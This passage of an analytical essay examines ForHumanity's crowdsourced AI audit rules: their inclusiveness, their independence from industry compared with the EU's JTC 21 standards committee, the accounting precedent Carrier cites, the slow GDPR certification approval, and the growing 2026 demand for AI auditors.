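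Carrier told Brunner in about 2020 that the best ideas about safety and ethics "are not specific to one nation or region", so he wanted experts from all over the world. In his May 2021 guide, Carrier recalled that a committee of seven men had designed the US system for setting accounting rules. He thought a committee like that would "fail miserably" with AI.

Local knowledge clearly matters in law. A lawyer in São Paulo will notice things about Brazilian law that a New Yorker would miss. ForHumanity has teams and privacy schemes for Brazil, India, Dubai and Bermuda.

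A varied group may also think of risks that companies ignore. In 2021, Carrier and colleagues told NIST that ForHumanity was developing a "Systemic Societal Impact" assessment for technologies such as language models and facial recognition. It would track a system's market share and how much authority people think it has, and require a new risk assessment when these passed a threshold. A company's engineers might not see rapid growth as a hazard. However, Carrier and colleagues did not say whether the idea came from the volunteers or from Carrier.

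A crowd should also be good at catching mistakes, but only if its members read the text. ForHumanity's 2023 audit manual wrongly gives socioeconomic status as an example of a protected characteristic in Scotland. The UK's Equality Act, which applies in Scotland, does not list it, although certain Scottish public bodies have to consider socioeconomic disadvantage in their strategic decisions. One error in a long manual proves little, but this one was missed when ForHumanity had over 1,500 contributors.

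Volunteers need time to read, and the group working on the EU's AI Act meets for three hours a week. Academics, and consultants who hope to find clients, can spare the time more easily than a delivery rider whose pay depends on an algorithm. Carrier's 2021 guide describes the team as coming from the academic, legal, policy, corporate and public sectors. ForHumanity welcomes people whom AI has harmed, but recruiting from those sectors is unlikely to bring in many of them.

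Standards bodies have the same difficulty. Participants in a discussion reported by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, said many bodies are open in principle, but their culture, complexity and cost exclude civil society and small firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) cites an estimate that one engineer who works on standards and travels to meetings costs a company $300,000 a year. ForHumanity has removed most of this expense because its volunteers pay no fee and meet online, but they still need time to take part and have thousands of rules to learn.

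The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* quotes an expert panel's finding that AI audit criteria still neglect insecure work and Indigenous peoples' control over their data. The panel was assessing the whole field, but a global crowd ought to fill gaps of this kind.

ForHumanity also limits how far its volunteers' knowledge can shape the rules. Carrier told Brunner that he wanted "a single set of global rules", but by 2023 ForHumanity put each country's laws and values above its own. For instance, it supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that doesn't support it. This fits its view that elected officials should make the law. But volunteers in such a country might know that a hiring tool harms women and still be unable to get a rule against it.

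### Independence from industry

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of Carrier's complaint about industry-funded standards bodies. The EU asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's technical standards. Their joint committee is called JTC 21.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said online that they were involved in the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, or 55% in total. Only 13 came from civil society. The count is incomplete because the committee publishes no list of members and some people don't advertise their work. But the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was better represented than in other safety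 regulation.

One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A company could try this at ForHumanity too. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, apparently from early 2021, Carrier said that volunteers need only provide a contact address and agree to the code of conduct. ForHumanity calls its criteria "impervious to corporate dilution", but these entry requirements wouldn't ensure that. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted consultants alongside companies, and by that method several of ForHumanity's directors would count as industry.

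Standards bodies defend themselves by pointing to their procedures. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, report that most have policies on openness, balance between interests, consensus and appeals. These policies are meant to stop one interest from dominating and to make drafters deal with objections. But the paper also reports that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, "sometimes dramatically".

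ForHumanity is not unusual in being open to everyone. IEEE's standards arm lets anyone in the world take part and invites public comment before approving a standard, according to IEEE SA (2022). In 2019, Carrier called IEEE's ethical guidelines "the Gold Standard" for gathering views from around the world and praised their use of crowdsourcing.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary consensus standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, given that ideal governance is unattainable. One advantage is that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to negotiate. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which is one written at the Commission's request, is also presumed to comply with the law. Following ForHumanity's rules does not give a company this presumption.

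Requiring consensus lets a determined minority hold out for a weaker text. Carrier and colleagues said ForHumanity would not automatically lower its standards for lack of international agreement, and would work in areas where standards bodies were too slow. Those are good reasons to have a second group of drafters, but a group that can override objections needs good judgement about which ones to override.

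ForHumanity says it does not aim to replace standards bodies. In 2021 its Fellows were working inside ISO, CEN, CENELEC and the British standards body. ForHumanity planned to adopt these bodies' definitions and consider their guidance, although it thought none of their existing requirements for AI were relevant to its schemes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, lists ForHumanity among the civil society groups at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, which had about 200 participants. Working through JTC 21 may be ForHumanity's best chance to influence companies in Europe, because the committee's standards can acquire legal effect, but it has to persuade a committee in which industry holds the majority.

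### Can outsiders see the drafts and the dissent?

In the Communications of the ACM essay, Carrier argued that a company that knows the audit rules in advance can design its systems to comply. The public also learns what it means to pass. This is a sound argument for publishing the rules, but not for crowdsourcing them. A ministry could write rules in secret, publish them a year before they took effect and give companies the same chance to prepare.

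Carrier argues separately that drafting should be open because the board decides better when it can see the objections. In 2019 he promised a process that would be transparent to everyone who chose to participate. The general public might have to wait longer to see the rules, because he wrote in the later essay that ForHumanity would publish them "as they are approved by regulators". But registration is free, so an outsider who wants to see the drafts can join.

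This compares well with JTC 21. ETUC says that all ongoing standards projects are confidential, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended. The committee's chair published a chart of its projects in 2024 and called doing so "highly unusual".

The dissent is harder to find, because Carrier promised to show it to the board, not the public. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which Carrier took as his model, prints its members' dissents with the standards they opposed, so readers can see which arguments were rejected. ForHumanity could do the same with little effort.

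Carrier is less keen on public dissent by members of company ethics committees. He told Pondering AI about Axon, which makes Tasers. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company proposed to put Tasers on drones, and nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned in protest. Carrier thought resigning in protest was "exactly the wrong approach". He believes committee members should advise in confidence and, if they can't accept the decision, leave quietly. But Axon paused the project as the members resigned, and the public might never have learned of their objections if they had followed his advice.

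Open rules also help people who want to evade them. Carrier admits that fraud "will ALWAYS defeat a transparent system", and cites the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. He says that Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, searched the accounting rules for loopholes and tailored contracts to fit them. Binary rules may make this easier, because a company can see exactly what counts as compliance. Carrier replies that most companies want to comply and that the rest get caught eventually, but Enron was caught too late for the employees who lost their jobs and pensions.

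### The accounting precedent

Carrier told Brunner he felt certain that his plan would work because "we have done this before." In his account, the accounting industry agreed on common rules in 1973, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made annual audits compulsory in 1975. He told Pondering AI that companies adopted the rules voluntarily in between, before the SEC began to require annual and quarterly reports (10-Ks and 10-Qs). In a 2021 paper for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Falco, Carrier and their colleagues write that the SEC made the 1973 rules compulsory in less than 18 months.

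Events happened in almost the reverse order. After the stock market crash, the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 introduced compulsory audits for companies that sold securities to the public or were listed on exchanges. The 10-K dates from the 1930s and the 10-Q from 1970. Committees of accountants had been writing accounting principles since the late 1930s, and the FASB replaced the last of these committees in 1973. The SEC recognised the new board's standards as authoritative that December. Falco and colleagues are right that recognition came quickly, but the SEC was recognising a new body to write rules for financial reporting that was already compulsory.

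Thousands of companies already needed audits when the FASB began, so it had a guaranteed market. ForHumanity has to create demand for its audits as well as write the rules.

Carrier's 2021 guide quotes John Biegler, a member of the committee that designed the FASB, who remembered a feeling that this was a "last chance" to keep accounting standard-setting in private hands. Accountants would hardly have worried about that unless the government already had the power to take over. Carrier calls the accountants' work "a form of self-preservation for their industry". AI companies might one day support private rules for the same reason, but they could back a body of their own instead of ForHumanity.

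The FASB invites public comments on its drafts, but its full-time members, not volunteers, make the decisions. Carrier concedes that its founders were not inclusive and presents crowdsourcing as an improvement on their method. It may be an improvement, but because it is a different method, the FASB's success is no evidence that it works.

Financial auditing is better evidence for Carrier's views on conflicts of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and Carrier put similar restrictions into ForHumanity's licences. But a licence binds only the firms that want to use ForHumanity's rules, while the Act covers every auditor of a US public company.

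Carrier also points out in his guide that an accountant trained in the 1970s would still find much of that training useful. He expects an AI auditor's knowledge to go out of date much sooner, and compares the pace of change to rewriting the tax code every few years. ForHumanity will therefore have to revise its rules often. A large crowd could help, but so could a small paid staff, who would be easier to rely on year after year.

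### What have regulators decided?

ForHumanity claims no legal authority for its rules. It submits them to governments that are willing to approve such schemes, and elsewhere hopes companies will adopt them voluntarily. The main test so far is its certification scheme for AI systems that process personal data, which is based on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the UK's version of it.

By September 2021, ForHumanity had submitted a scheme to the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its August 2023 manual still refers to approval as a future event. In about mid-2024, Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, was reviewing the scheme. He hoped for approval in the next 6 to 12 months and said it would be the first such scheme for AI in the world, which suggests that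 the UK version had not been approved by then.

Carrier was still waiting for approval when he spoke to Pondering AI, after the November 2024 US election. In June 2026, the EDPB's *Certification* page listed eight opinions on other organisations' criteria since December 2024, the newest from April 2026, but none on ForHumanity's. In August 2026, about two years after Carrier's forecast, ForHumanity's website still described what would happen "if approved".

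Approval can take a long time. A scheme usually goes through a national regulator first. France's regulator, CNIL, allows itself four months, which it can extend by two, and then needs several more months to consult its European counterparts, according to its *How to get a certification mechanism approved?*. But the European board can act quickly. PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification* reports that a German regulator submitted one scheme on 28 April 2025 and received the board's opinion on 8 July. ForHumanity's scheme may therefore have spent most of its time with a national regulator, or gone back for changes. ForHumanity mentions only "European Data Authorities" and doesn't say which one is reviewing the scheme.

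The delay doesn't show that the volunteers wrote bad rules, because a regulator can find many faults without rejecting the whole text. The German scheme, for example, received 26 recommendations for changes. But other organisations have got through the process, so companies that want an approved GDPR certificate can already get one elsewhere. Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance* that the board first approved a general scheme called Europrivacy in October 2022 and an updated version in April 2026.

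### Audits and results

When the AI Data & Analytics Network asked for tangible results, Carrier mentioned the European review, "numerous groups" that license the rules, the people taking ForHumanity's courses and its growing membership. He didn't name a licensee or mention a completed audit. He told Pondering AI, again without giving names, that buyers of AI had started asking suppliers about bias and data protection, and that some organisations were ready for outside checks before the law required them.

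Carrier wants outside audits to be compulsory for all high-risk AI, but European law creates less demand for them than he would like. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the AI Act lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. They can still choose to hire an outside auditor to apply ForHumanity's scheme.

The results Carrier listed all measure ForHumanity's activity, not its effect on AI systems. A better test would be to compare certified systems with similar uncertified ones, or to give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach the same verdict.

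Critics have raised this problem about AI auditing as a whole. Pondering AI's host told Carrier that Rumman Chowdhury, who organises public tests of AI systems, had complained that evaluation methods lack rigour and create a "false hope of remedy". Carrier agreed, and blamed companies for doing too little to check their data and models. But the criticism also applies to audit rules, since volunteers can agree that a rule is sensible without testing whether it reduces harm. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has long taken part in standards work, similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can follow every prescribed step for detecting and correcting bias "and then the harm may still be there".

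### The demand for auditors in 2026

Governments became much more interested in AI audits in 2026. California and dozens of countries want to make them compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) saw a "giant loophole" in the White House's AI deal, which involves independent assessments, and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

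Illinois passed an audit law in July 2026 that measures companies against their own promises. Carrier and Brown would not call that an independent audit, because the company writes the rules. Massachusetts is considering a stricter law, which would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*).

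These plans do not seem to include ForHumanity's rules or trainees. Irwin's examples of organisations in the field are METR, which tests advanced models for the companies that make them, and AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits. AVERI's work is close to ForHumanity's, so ForHumanity now has competition in writing the rules as well.

ForHumanity's trainees could relieve only part of the shortage of auditors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about a company's internal governance. The trainees could help with governance, for example by checking whether a company's safety committee met and what it decided, but they would need other skills to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It is also unclear how many are qualified even for the governance work, because Carrier's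 figure of 1,600 counts everyone who had joined the training centre, whether or not they had passed the exam.
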